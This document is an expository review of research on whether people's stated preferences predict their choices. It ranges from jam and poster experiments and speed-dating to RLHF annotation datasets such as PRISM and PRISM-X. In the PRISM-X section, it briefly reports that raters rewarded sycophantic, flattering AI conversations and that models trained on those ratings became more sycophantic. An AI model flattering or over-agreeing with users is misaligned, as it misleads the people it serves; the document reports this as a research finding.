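Asking people why they prefer an option, in order to learn which features matter to them, may change the preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for the students who didn't analyse their reasons.

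In a second study, students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others considered how every piece of information about the courses affected them, which is close to answering a long series of questions about individual features. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, and that considering every piece of information made the courses seem more alike.

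Experts' opinions aren't an ideal standard for personal taste, because a student can like a jam that experts dislike without being wrong. In 1993 Wilson and several colleagues therefore used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. Students looked at two types of poster, art prints and humorous pictures, and took one home. Those who had first thought about their reasons chose the humorous type more often, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their posters than the other students.

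The explanation was that people mention features that are easy to put into words, base a new preference on them, and later return to their original feeling. For example, it may be easier to say what is funny about a cartoon than what is lovely about a Monet. If this is right, giving reasons should do the most harm to choices about things like jam and pictures, and less to choices about flats, where rent and commuting time are both important and easy to state. The studies don't establish that giving reasons makes people choose worse in general.

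Slovic is more hopeful about reasons. He suggests that a patient facing a difficult medical decision could weigh different justifications until they have a good rationale, which might protect them from regret. This could be true of choosing an operation but not of choosing a poster, because a patient has little initial feeling about an unfamiliar treatment to return to, and may need to explain the decision to relatives for years. For annotators, the more immediate concern is the order of the questions. If they have to say which feature mattered before they record their choice, the question may change the choice it is meant to explain. Asking afterwards avoids this for the current pair, but may still affect the choice on the next one.

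### The same question on another day

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how much people's answers change when the question stays the same. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, life years gained, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session. The order of the features and the patients was shuffled each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

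The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions, typically about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so only 34 to 38 percent of the time, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. A rate of 6 percent is therefore fairly steady, while 20 percent is more than halfway to random.

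Answers were most stable for pairs in which one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. They were less stable when each patient was better on two features, or each on four. They were also less stable for people who used more features. People who took longer to answer were slightly less stable too, perhaps because people take longest over the pairs they find hard to decide.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Each person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Of the 404 people, 147 were relatively stable in both their repeated answers and their models, and this group came to rely more on their most important feature over time. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both measures and kept changing how much importance they gave to different features. Models trained on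 individual choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group.

People who come to rely more on one feature may be tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they think. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that the two can't be distinguished from choices alone. They recommend collecting more information about people's reasons, though Wilson's experiments suggest that this should be done with care.

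At the end of the fifth session, which 132 people completed, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. On the scores, the gap between reported and fitted importance was largest for people whose repeated answers were most stable. These people used few features but said that more had influenced them.

This difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and there was no clear difference between the groups in their rankings or written descriptions. The scoring scale may also explain part of the difference. Each score ran from −3 to 3, and the researchers compared its size with the fitted importance. A person who gave one feature 80 percent of the weight and two others 10 percent each might reasonably score them 3, 1 and 1, which converts to 60, 20 and 20 percent. They couldn't score either minor feature any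 lower without claiming that it had no influence. Someone who spread their weight widely wouldn't have this problem. The result still doesn't support the idea that stable choosers are the ones who know their weights.

### Answers without a preference

A changed answer may mean that there was no preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' responses. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's survey answers on political issues changed almost at random over time. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

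Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot, which carry some information, and from errors such as misreading the task. They accept that many judgements reflect stable preferences, particularly those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They are concerned about harder questions of values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

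Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases in which someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

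The 57 percent covers only the 44 cases that were already inconsistent, not all annotations. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4 percent of the 683 pairs, though the researchers didn't classify the pairs with small differences in text. They also used the content to decide between the categories, counting erratic ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude and varying ratings of a controversial answer as a constructed preference. Their finding that inconsistencies on generic content were all non-attitudes follows largely from that rule.

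Evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases and by no more than 15 in 70.8 percent. In the most extreme case, both requests asked for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the request that mentioned rapidly increasing reactivity 100 and the one that mentioned maximising power output 0. With only three pairs, these figures depend heavily on whether the requests in each pair really were equivalent. A reader might see more malice in the first reactor request, but it's still hard to justify a rating of 0 for the second.

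These inconsistencies may not cancel out when developers average many people's answers. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues think this suggests that unstable answers bias the results towards permissiveness. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent people could favour strict annotators just for being strict. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

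Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing answers for consistency before treating them as preferences. Developers would repeat some items on another day, reword others and vary the order, using a small sample to keep the cost down. They would have to test the answers directly, because people's backgrounds and personalities did little to predict who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also reply to the objection that better statistical models could account for the noise. An annotator who picks one response 75 percent of the time may have a real but weak preference, which such a model can represent. But a model that treats all inconsistency as noise can't distinguish that person from one who is reacting to the wording or has no view.

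The test would probably work well for ratings of greetings. It is less suitable for the kidney decisions, where someone may care about all eight features and still answer differently on another day because the two patients have equally strong claims. Throwing out that person's answers would give more influence to people who follow a simple rule. A developer could instead keep the answers and record that the choice was close.

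People can also pass the consistency test by always choosing the longer response, whether or not they care about length. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency can't reveal when annotators understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may still give the same answers every time. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and checking statistically whether different groups use the same criterion differently.

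## Do stated features predict what people later buy, choose and enjoy?

Companies want to know which features will sell before they build a product, so market researchers have a practical reason to compare asking people with watching them choose. They call direct questioning self-explication. The main alternative is conjoint analysis, which Green and Srinivasan describe in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* as a set of techniques for measuring the trade-offs buyers make among products with many features. As in policy capturing, researchers show people whole products and infer the value of each feature from their reactions. Researchers originally collected ratings or rankings, but *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Eggers, Sattler and colleagues, describes a shift towards studying choices.

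Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, cite an estimate of about 400 commercial conjoint studies a year in the early 1980s and think the number probably passed 1,000 in the 1990s. They think conjoint analysis became popular partly because people presumed it was more valid than simpler, cheaper techniques.

### How to ask directly

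In the basic form of self-explication, people score the levels of each feature and say how important it is, and the researcher combines the answers into a weighted sum. But importance ratings don't force people to make trade-offs, so people can easily call everything important.

Srinivasan and Netzer, in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, developed a version of self-explication for products with ten or more features. People first rank the features. A program then selects the pairs of features that should reveal the most about each person, and the person divides a fixed number of points between the two features in each pair.

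Suppose someone choosing a camera splits 100 points 60–40 between price and zoom, and 60–40 between zoom and battery life. Price then counts 1.5 times as much as zoom, and zoom 1.5 times as much as battery life, so the weights are about 47, 32 and 21 percent. To be consistent, this person should split the points between price and battery life about 69–31. If they answer 60–40 instead, the program can use the discrepancy to estimate how uncertain the weights are.

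### Tests against conjoint analysis

In 1997, researchers tried to combine the two approaches in a method called customised conjoint analysis. They asked people directly about all the features, ran a conjoint study on the ones each person considered most important, and merged the results. To their surprise, the direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the merged results, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

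Srinivasan and Netzer tested their method on digital cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14. It predicted people's choices significantly better than two computerised forms of conjoint analysis, and better than ordinary self-explication. In an early version of the work, they reported that it was 35 to 52 percent better at predicting people's top choices. If a rival method predicted the top choice 40 percent of the time, theirs would do so 54 to 61 percent of the time.

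Other methods sometimes predict better than self-explication. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products*, Park, Ding and Rao (2007) used a web-based "upgrading" method to learn which features and levels people valued. When they tested both methods on the same people, upgrading predicted better.

We should discount the last two results a little, because in both cases the winning method was the researchers' own. The 1997 result is more convincing, because the researchers were introducing the combined method and found that it did no better than its simpler component. Overall, these tests don't support the presumption that inferring weights is more accurate than asking for them, but they do suggest that how one asks matters a lot.

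These tests also come from market research, where people usually make the test choices in a survey rather than in a shop. A person might choose one camera by applying their stated weights to a table of features, then buy a different one after holding it.

### Why direct questions do well

These results seem hard to reconcile with the introspection experiments, in which people confidently gave wrong reasons. One explanation is that conjoint analysis works less well when products have many features. If a camera has 12 features with three levels each, a conjoint study has to estimate 24 values for each person, and each choice provides only a little information about any of them, whereas self-explication gets an answer about every feature. Adding more conjoint questions helps less than expected, because people process less and less of what they see as the questions go on.

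Price and battery life are also noticeable, plausible influences, which Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately. Dawes showed that a formula with the right features and signs can predict well even when its weights are poor.

The questions may also help people work out what they want. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding argue that unstructured methods such as focus groups and conversations depend on people first doing a task that makes them reflect on their preferences. If so, an AI developer might get better answers about features by letting users compare some real examples first. Some of the consistency measured in a survey would also come from taking the survey.

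### Four-minute dates

Eastwick and Finkel (2007), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, tested whether people know how much different features of a partner matter to them. One or two weeks before a speed-dating event, 163 undergraduates rated how important physical attractiveness, earning prospects and personable qualities such as dependability were in an ideal partner. They also said how much each would affect their decisions after a four-minute date.

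Each student then went on 9 to 13 dates. After each date, they rated the other person on the same features and recorded their own desire and sense of chemistry. Later they said whom they would like to meet again. For each student, the researchers calculated how strongly interest rose with each feature across all the dates, and treated this as the feature's revealed weight. If students knew their own weights, then the more a student said looks mattered, the more their interest should have depended on looks.

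Eastwick and Finkel found no reliable link between students' stated and revealed preferences. They calculated 72 correlations between the two, using different questions, measures of interest and ways of scoring. Two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, while chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual threshold. Students who wanted a partner with good earning prospects before the event tended to want the same a month later (a correlation of 0.53), so their stated preferences weren't just careless answers.

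The average differences between men's and women's stated preferences also didn't appear on the dates. When asked, men gave looks more importance than women did, and women gave earning prospects more importance than men did. But on the dates, attractiveness correlated with interest at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, and earning prospects at 0.19 for men and 0.16 for women.

Li, Yong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*. According to ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things*, their experiments found the traditional sex differences in real-life settings. That would confirm what men and women say on average, but it wouldn't show whether a man who says he cares unusually much about looks cares more than other men.

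The speed-dating result is also less decisive than its 72 correlations suggest, because a dozen dates give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. If the true correlation were 0.3, and the reliabilities of the stated and revealed preferences were 0.5 and 0.4, the expected observed correlation would be 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.13. That is below the 0.15 or so needed for significance with 163 people. The study is good evidence against strong self-insight, but it could easily have missed a modest amount.

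### A personal pattern or a shared ideal

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries, enough to detect modest effects. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their actual partner on the same traits or, if they were single, the person they most wanted to be with. They also answered six questions about how they felt about that person, such as whether they were romantically interested.

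People tend to be happy with partners who match their ideals, but this doesn't show that they know what they individually want, because almost everyone wants a loyal partner and is happier with one. To separate what a person wants from what everyone wants, the researchers subtracted the average rating for each trait before comparing ideals with partners. The example below uses invented numbers for four traits.

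| Trait | Average ideal | One person's ideal | Average partner | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Funny | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Ambitious | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Religious | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

This person wants a partner who is more religious than most people want, and cares less than most about humour and ambition. Partner A differs from the average partner in exactly the same way, so A's match with this personal pattern is 1.00, but A's traits correlate at only 0.09 with the average ideal. Partner B is close to the average ideal (1.00) but is a very poor match for this person's own pattern (−0.95).

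In the real data, both kinds of match predicted how people felt about their partners, but the shared ideal predicted it much better.

| What the partner matches | Effect by itself | Effect when both are in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The shared ideal | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| The person's own pattern | 0.19 | 0.11 |

An effect of 0.19 means that if one person's match is one standard deviation better than another's, we should expect the first person's feelings to be 0.19 standard deviations more positive. Suppose we pick two participants at random and guess that the one with the better match is happier with their partner. If the scores follow a bell curve, we will be right about 56 percent of the time using their personal patterns and 62 percent using the shared ideal.

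Eastwick and colleagues tested whether individual traits made more difference to people who said they wanted them more, and found only a tiny effect. On average, a trait had an effect of 0.27 on people's feelings, and this rose by only 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in how much they said they wanted it. Detecting an increase that small reliably would take about 4,475 participants, so it isn't surprising that Eastwick and Finkel did not detect it with 163.

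An effect of 0.04 understates how well people know themselves, because the effect would have been small even if everyone had reported perfectly how much each trait mattered to them. Differences between people in how much weight they gave a typical trait explained only about 3 percent of the variation in their romantic feelings, so perfect reports would have produced an effect of only about √0.03, or 0.17. An effect of 0.04 therefore implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between how much people say a trait matters to them and how much it does. The 0.2 is a crude estimate, since the 3 percent comes from ratings of four people per participant and the 0.04 from ratings of one.

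Religiosity had the largest effect, at 0.13, and the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.6. A partner's religiosity made almost no difference to people's feelings on average, but that average combines people who want a religious partner with people who don't. Warmth and trustworthiness, which nearly everyone wants, had an effect of zero. A question about one feature may therefore be most useful when people disagree about whether the feature is good. For example, asking users whether they want jokes might reveal far more about how they differ than asking whether they want accurate answers.

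As a group, participants knew quite well which traits mattered to them. The ranking of the 35 traits by stated desirability correlated at about 0.85 with the ranking by how strongly each trait predicted romantic feelings. Loyalty came first in one ranking and second in the other. The main exceptions were physical. Being a good lover was around 12th in stated desirability but first as a predictor, and smelling good rose from 15th to fourth. Patience fell from tenth to 18th.

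These figures may overstate how well people know what they want, because participants rated their own partners. Someone in love may see their ideals in whoever they are with, or adjust their ideals to fit. To test whether people adjust their ideals, the researchers followed 189 Americans who had stated their ideals while single and had a new partner about three and a half months later. The match with their personal pattern still had an effect of 0.24, so people hadn't simply changed their ideals after meeting someone. But among 687 people who were single both times, earlier ideals had no effect on how they felt about the person they most desired (0.01). Eastwick and colleagues suggest that rejections in the meantime may have changed these people's ideals, or that people see their ideals in someone they desire only if they have just been reminded of those ideals.

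### Why cameras are easier than partners

The two fields' results differ partly because they score predictions differently. Market researchers count every choice a method predicts correctly, including choices anyone would make, such as the cheaper of two similar cameras. The speed-dating test measured only whether people knew how their preferences differed from other people's. To test camera choices the same way, researchers would have to predict each person's choices from everyone else's average weights, then measure how much the person's own stated weights improve the prediction. A developer who wants to personalise an AI system needs to know the size of that improvement, but the average weights may be enough to choose a default setting that suits most people.

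Buyers and daters also learn about features differently. A camera's box states its zoom and battery life, so buyers can apply their weights to the same facts they were asked about. A dater has to judge from a conversation whether someone is funny, and attraction may affect that judgement, just as a warm manner made the teacher's accent more appealing in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese university students, notes that shared values and responsibility are familiar ways of describing a good partner. Physical attraction may depend more on a particular person's voice, manner and conversation, which are harder to specify in advance.

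Two findings support this explanation. UT News' *Review of research calls into question sex differences* (2013) reports a meta-analysis, co-authored by Eastwick, which found that looks matter more to men than to women when people consider partners they have never met, for example from online profiles. This matches what both sexes say, but the difference disappears once people have met face to face. When Cash and Oppenheimer described dating partners by six listed facts, people knew how much weight they gave each fact about as well as they did for homes. People can evidently judge their own romantic preferences when the features come in a list. A chatbot's answer has features of both kinds, since a reader can see its length at a glance but has to read it to judge whether it is tactful.

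Experience may also matter. Most adults have often decided whether a better product is worth a higher price, but few have often chosen among several willing partners. But experience alone doesn't guarantee insight. Eastwick and Finkel cite a 1982 study in which people had almost no idea how their sleep affected their mood, despite a lifetime of experience. People may learn more from shopping because the price tag makes the trade-off explicit.

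Finally, the camera studies end once someone has chosen, while the partner studies measure how people feel. People usually state their preferences in a calm mood, which may not help them predict what will excite them. Someone might tell friends that they want a reliable partner, then fall for someone unpredictable. Stated weights did little to predict which song people would enjoy most in Cash and Oppenheimer's experiment, and analysing their reasons moved people's jam ratings away from the experts'. But the difference between choosing and feeling can't be the whole explanation, because the speed-daters' stated preferences also failed to predict whom they chose to meet again. We still lack a study of how people feel about their cameras after a few months of use. Stated weights might be good at predicting which camera people buy but poor at predicting how satisfied they are with it.

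## What people say they value in AI responses and what they reward

To test whether people know what they want from a chatbot's answers, researchers need both people's stated preferences and their ratings of actual responses. PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, contains both. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024).

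In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries used sliders to show how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. The qualities included whether responses were factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, whether they covered different viewpoints, and whether they reflected the user's values. Most participants then had about six short conversations with AI models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer had done on each of those seven qualities, and how much each quality had counted in choosing it.

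Kirk and colleagues found that these reasons correlated only weakly with the importance people had given the same qualities in the survey. One likely reason is that people called nearly everything important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100, factuality 89 and good writing 87. People disagreed most about the importance of reflecting the user's values, which averaged only 54, and of safety.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the survey answers with 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 responses. Because so many sliders were near the top, they used relative priorities, which measure how far each quality was above or below a person's own average. They also compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same message, so that generous raters and easy questions couldn't distort the results.

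### Features the survey left out

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response's text. They chose seven to stand in for the qualities in the survey and five that the survey hadn't mentioned. The table shows how much a rating changed, on average, when a feature increased by one standard deviation and the other features, the model and the position on the screen stayed the same.

| Feature | Quality it stood for in the survey | Change in rating (points) |
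|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the user's message | Helpful | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Well written | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safe | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write about 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting people's preferences. The models didn't follow this exactly, and the median response had 57 words.

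Several people had asked for short or concise answers in the survey's free-text box. That doesn't contradict the result, because someone can dislike 500-word answers and still prefer 70 words to 40. PRISM can't show where the preference reverses, since the models could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 190 words. This limit also cut some answers off, and 12.9 percent of responses ended mid-sentence.

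Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did. Even with all twelve features, plus the model and the position, the formula explained only about a quarter of the variation between responses to the same message, so people were evidently also responding to things these simple measures missed.

### Three ways to measure a quality

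Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. Their simplest measure was a text proxy, a single feature that a program can calculate. To measure how factual and informative a response was, it counted numbers and capitalised words. Another measure combined all twelve text features, giving more weight to those that correlated with participants' own ratings of the quality. For factuality, length had a large weight because people saw longer responses as more factual.

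The remaining measure scored each response by how other participants had rated the model that wrote it, regardless of the response's text. If they had found a model's responses especially safe, all of its responses got a high safety score. Chen and colleagues calculated these scores from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so that nobody's own ratings could create a match.

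Suppose two people rate the same pair of responses, one of which has more numbers and names by one standard deviation. If stated priorities guide ratings, the person who places factuality one standard deviation higher among their priorities should favour the more detailed response by a larger margin. Averaged over the seven qualities, the extra margin was 0.09 points with text proxies such as numbers and names, which was not distinguishable from zero. It was 0.42 points with the combined text features and 0.93 with the models' reputations.

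The extra margin of 0.09 could mean that people have little self-insight. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weights people gave to the seven proxies had an average standard deviation of about 1.7 points across people. If stated priorities had captured these differences perfectly, the extra margin would have been at least 1.7 points. Even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.25, implies a correlation of at most about 0.15 between stated priorities and the weights on the proxies. This estimate is rough because some of the differences between people may be noise.

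But most of the proxies were poor measures of the qualities. The proxy for "factual" counted numbers and names, so a made-up date counted as much as a real one. Someone who values accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer responses that score higher on it, and the count had almost no association with how factual people found a response (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Warnings and caveats were no better as a measure of how safe people found a response.

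Poor measurement may not be the whole explanation. The proxies for good writing and for covering different viewpoints corresponded somewhat to what people perceived (0.09 and 0.08), but stated priorities didn't clearly predict the weights on those proxies either. The best evidence of a match was that people who rated helpfulness as more important gave more weight to relevance, although this was statistically reliable only when Chen and colleagues used the original slider scores instead of relative priorities.

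The result for reputations is better evidence of self-insight. People who said they valued a particular quality tended to favour models that others thought were good at it. Models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others too, so people might have been rewarding models that were better overall. But when Chen and colleagues removed the effect of this general reputation, an extra margin of 0.29 points remained. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, the margin averaged −0.06.

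However, the 0.93-point margin is small, given that the best and worst responses to a message typically differed by 52 points. Reputations also average many people's judgements, which makes them less noisy than a word count, so the better match may be partly due to more reliable measurement. And because a reputation describes a model rather than an individual answer, the result doesn't establish that people who value safety can recognise a safe answer.

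The reasons people gave for individual choices also matched their perceptions. People who said they chose a response because it was creative had usually rated it as creative (a standardised association of 0.55). The reasons had almost no connection with measured features of the text. People gave their reasons and ratings one straight after the other, once the conversation had ended, so some of the agreement could come from wanting to be consistent, or from a good overall impression raising every rating.

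### Requests for shorter or longer answers

After each conversation, participants could write what they would change. Some said the answers were too long or too vague, which is much more specific than saying that AI should be helpful. A program found that 7 percent of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 percent asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

These requests did predict how much weight people gave length. Chen and colleagues calculated that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would give length about 3 points less weight than someone who never asked for a change, a difference of more than half the average weight of 5.56. The link was weaker but still present when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities for the seven general qualities did not detectably improve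 the prediction.

The original slider scores did add some information. People who said it was important for AI to reflect their values rewarded length less, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. This may be chance, or it may reflect some other difference between these people and the rest. Either way, it would be a strange reason to give someone shorter answers.

The evidence from requests is limited. When an independent reader checked a sample, about three quarters of the requests the program had found were real, but it had missed around four fifths of all requests. Requests also didn't predict how much weight people gave length in the same conversation, possibly because people ask for shorter answers just after reading several long ones, whatever they generally prefer. People wrote the requests after reading some answers, so we can't tell whether a question about length would have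 worked as well in the original survey.

Still, a developer who wants to know how long someone would like answers to be should probably ask about length, preferably after showing them a few examples, rather than infer it from how much they value helpfulness.

### How much personal information helps

PRISM's participants seemed to differ in a stable way in how much weight they gave to length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would prefer shorter answers, all else being equal. To personalise an AI system, a developer also has to find out what each person wants, and the participants provided too few ratings for that.

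Identifying those people is much harder. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02 across the twelve features. In simulations with so few conversations, the correlation was about this low even when people's differences were real. A developer therefore can't use a weight for length calculated from six conversations to tell a user that they are wrong about their preferences.

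The weights also depended on the situation. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and refusals lowered ratings by 1.18 points less. Length also counted for more when users wrote longer messages. The weight on length varied about as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Someone thinking of recipes might sincerely say that they like short answers, then reward a long answer about abortion. A question about length would therefore need to specify the kind of request.

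Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher in a conversation that wasn't in the program's training data. A formula that used the same weights for everyone was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding personal information changed that accuracy as follows.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests and other comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
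| Which models the person had rated highly before | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, applied to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Person's own feature weights, from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

An improvement of 0.13 points means 13 more correct predictions in every 10,000. Replacing the formula with a more flexible one, still without any personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points, or 111 more correct predictions per 10,000. Personal information can lower accuracy because the program also learns accidental patterns that cause wrong predictions.

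These figures give little support to developers who would rather infer people's preferences from their behavior than ask about them. Past ratings did clearly better than stated preferences in only one of six direct comparisons. With about six conversations per person, neither source added much to what the program could learn from other people's ratings.

### A hundred choices between passages of fiction

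More choices per person should make individual tastes easier to learn. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, their favourite genres and how important they found twelve qualities of a text, such as rich characters or an original style. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs, with passages of about 150 words. Readers often disagreed about the same pair, so their tastes did differ in ways that could be predicted.

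A language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 percent accuracy, while the best method that used the survey answers reached about 62 to 63 percent. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use.

However, the comparison probably makes choices look like better predictors than they are. The researchers tested the language model on the same ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and reported its best result. If ten programs guessed independently at random on ten pairs, the best of them would get about 74 percent right on average. Successive rounds of training are much more alike than independent guesses, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could account for a good part of the gap. A simpler formula, for which they didn't select the best round, predicted about 62 percent of choices from a reader's earlier choices,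 compared with 61 percent for an AI model that saw only the reader's survey answers and demographics.

That doesn't show that the survey answers were useful either. The AI model already had some information about what readers generally like, and the best survey-based method also used the choices of the whole group. Chung and colleagues don't report how well these methods would have predicted individual readers' choices without the survey, so we can't tell how much of the 61 to 63 percent came from what people said about themselves.

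They suggest that the survey may have missed relevant aspects of taste, that 60 readers may be too few, or that stated preferences may be unhelpful or even contradict people's choices. The first seems likely for at least some questions. A reader may truthfully say that a gripping plot is very important, but a 150-word passage has little room for a plot.

### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's participants back in 2025, and 530 took part. Each saw the description of ideal AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, and 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure may be a little too high, because people readily endorse views presented as their own, as the experiments with swapped annotations showed. Almost half edited the text, though usually not by much. Their general wishes seem to have been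 fairly stable, even though the share who used AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent.

The participants then talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second was further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also learned a short code for each user from that person's own ratings. The fourth was a generic model with written instructions that gave demographic facts about the user, either alone or with a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings.

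On a 100-point scale, training on everyone's ratings raised the generic model's score by 4.33 points, and personalised training raised it by 5.78. Personalisation therefore added about 1.5 points, much less than the gain from learning what people generally like. The model with written instructions scored 3.61 points below the generic one.

The study doesn't show that people dislike getting what they asked for. Instructions that included the summary earned an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographics alone. The model with instructions also wrote the shortest first responses, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose the model with instructions. They add that they used fairly small models and didn't optimise the instructions,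 so better models might use the same information well.

Length mattered a great deal in this experiment too. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that people would pick a first response rose by a factor of 1.57. If four responses are otherwise equally attractive, making one 100 characters longer raises its chance of being picked from 25 to about 34 percent.

People also gave higher ratings to conversations in which the AI was more sycophantic, agreeing too readily or flattering them, even when length was the same. Some participants in the original survey had asked for AI that would challenge their views. The results don't show whether those participants also rewarded flattery, but a developer who trains on the average rating will produce a more flattering model. The two models trained on PRISM ratings were more sycophantic than the others.

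PRISM-X also shows how much people's apparent preferences depend on how researchers measure them. People gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 69 percent of cases, and to the model they said they would pay the most for in 72 percent. But these explicit judgements matched behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Someone's stated priorities could therefore match their ratings well and still look wrong to a researcher who measured how long they kept chatting.

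Participants found it much more acceptable for AI systems to learn what they want from their own statements or judgements than to infer it from things like demographics or chat history (74 compared with 53 out of 100). That is a reason to ask people even when asking doesn't improve predictions much.

### Looking for features without a list

All these studies began with features that researchers had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a program to find how paired responses differed across seven datasets. The program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and describes the difference using about four features out of 32. An AI model then names each feature after looking at examples. A formula estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred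 when length stays the same.

In PRISM, refusing to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, and expressing a firm opinion lowered it by 8, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9. Someone who asks for "neutral" answers might therefore mean a balanced discussion and be annoyed by an AI that refuses to discuss the subject.

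The same feature could have opposite effects in different datasets. Reddit users preferred informal language and jokes, while PRISM's participants disliked them. Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can only reveal preferences about features that differ between its responses, just as rent can't affect a choice between flats with the same rent.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features their program found with 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their choices in another dataset. The explanation matched at least one feature that distinguished the two responses in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen features that did not distinguish them. So people often mentioned real differences between the responses, but those differences may not have decided their choices.

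### Do people want more words?

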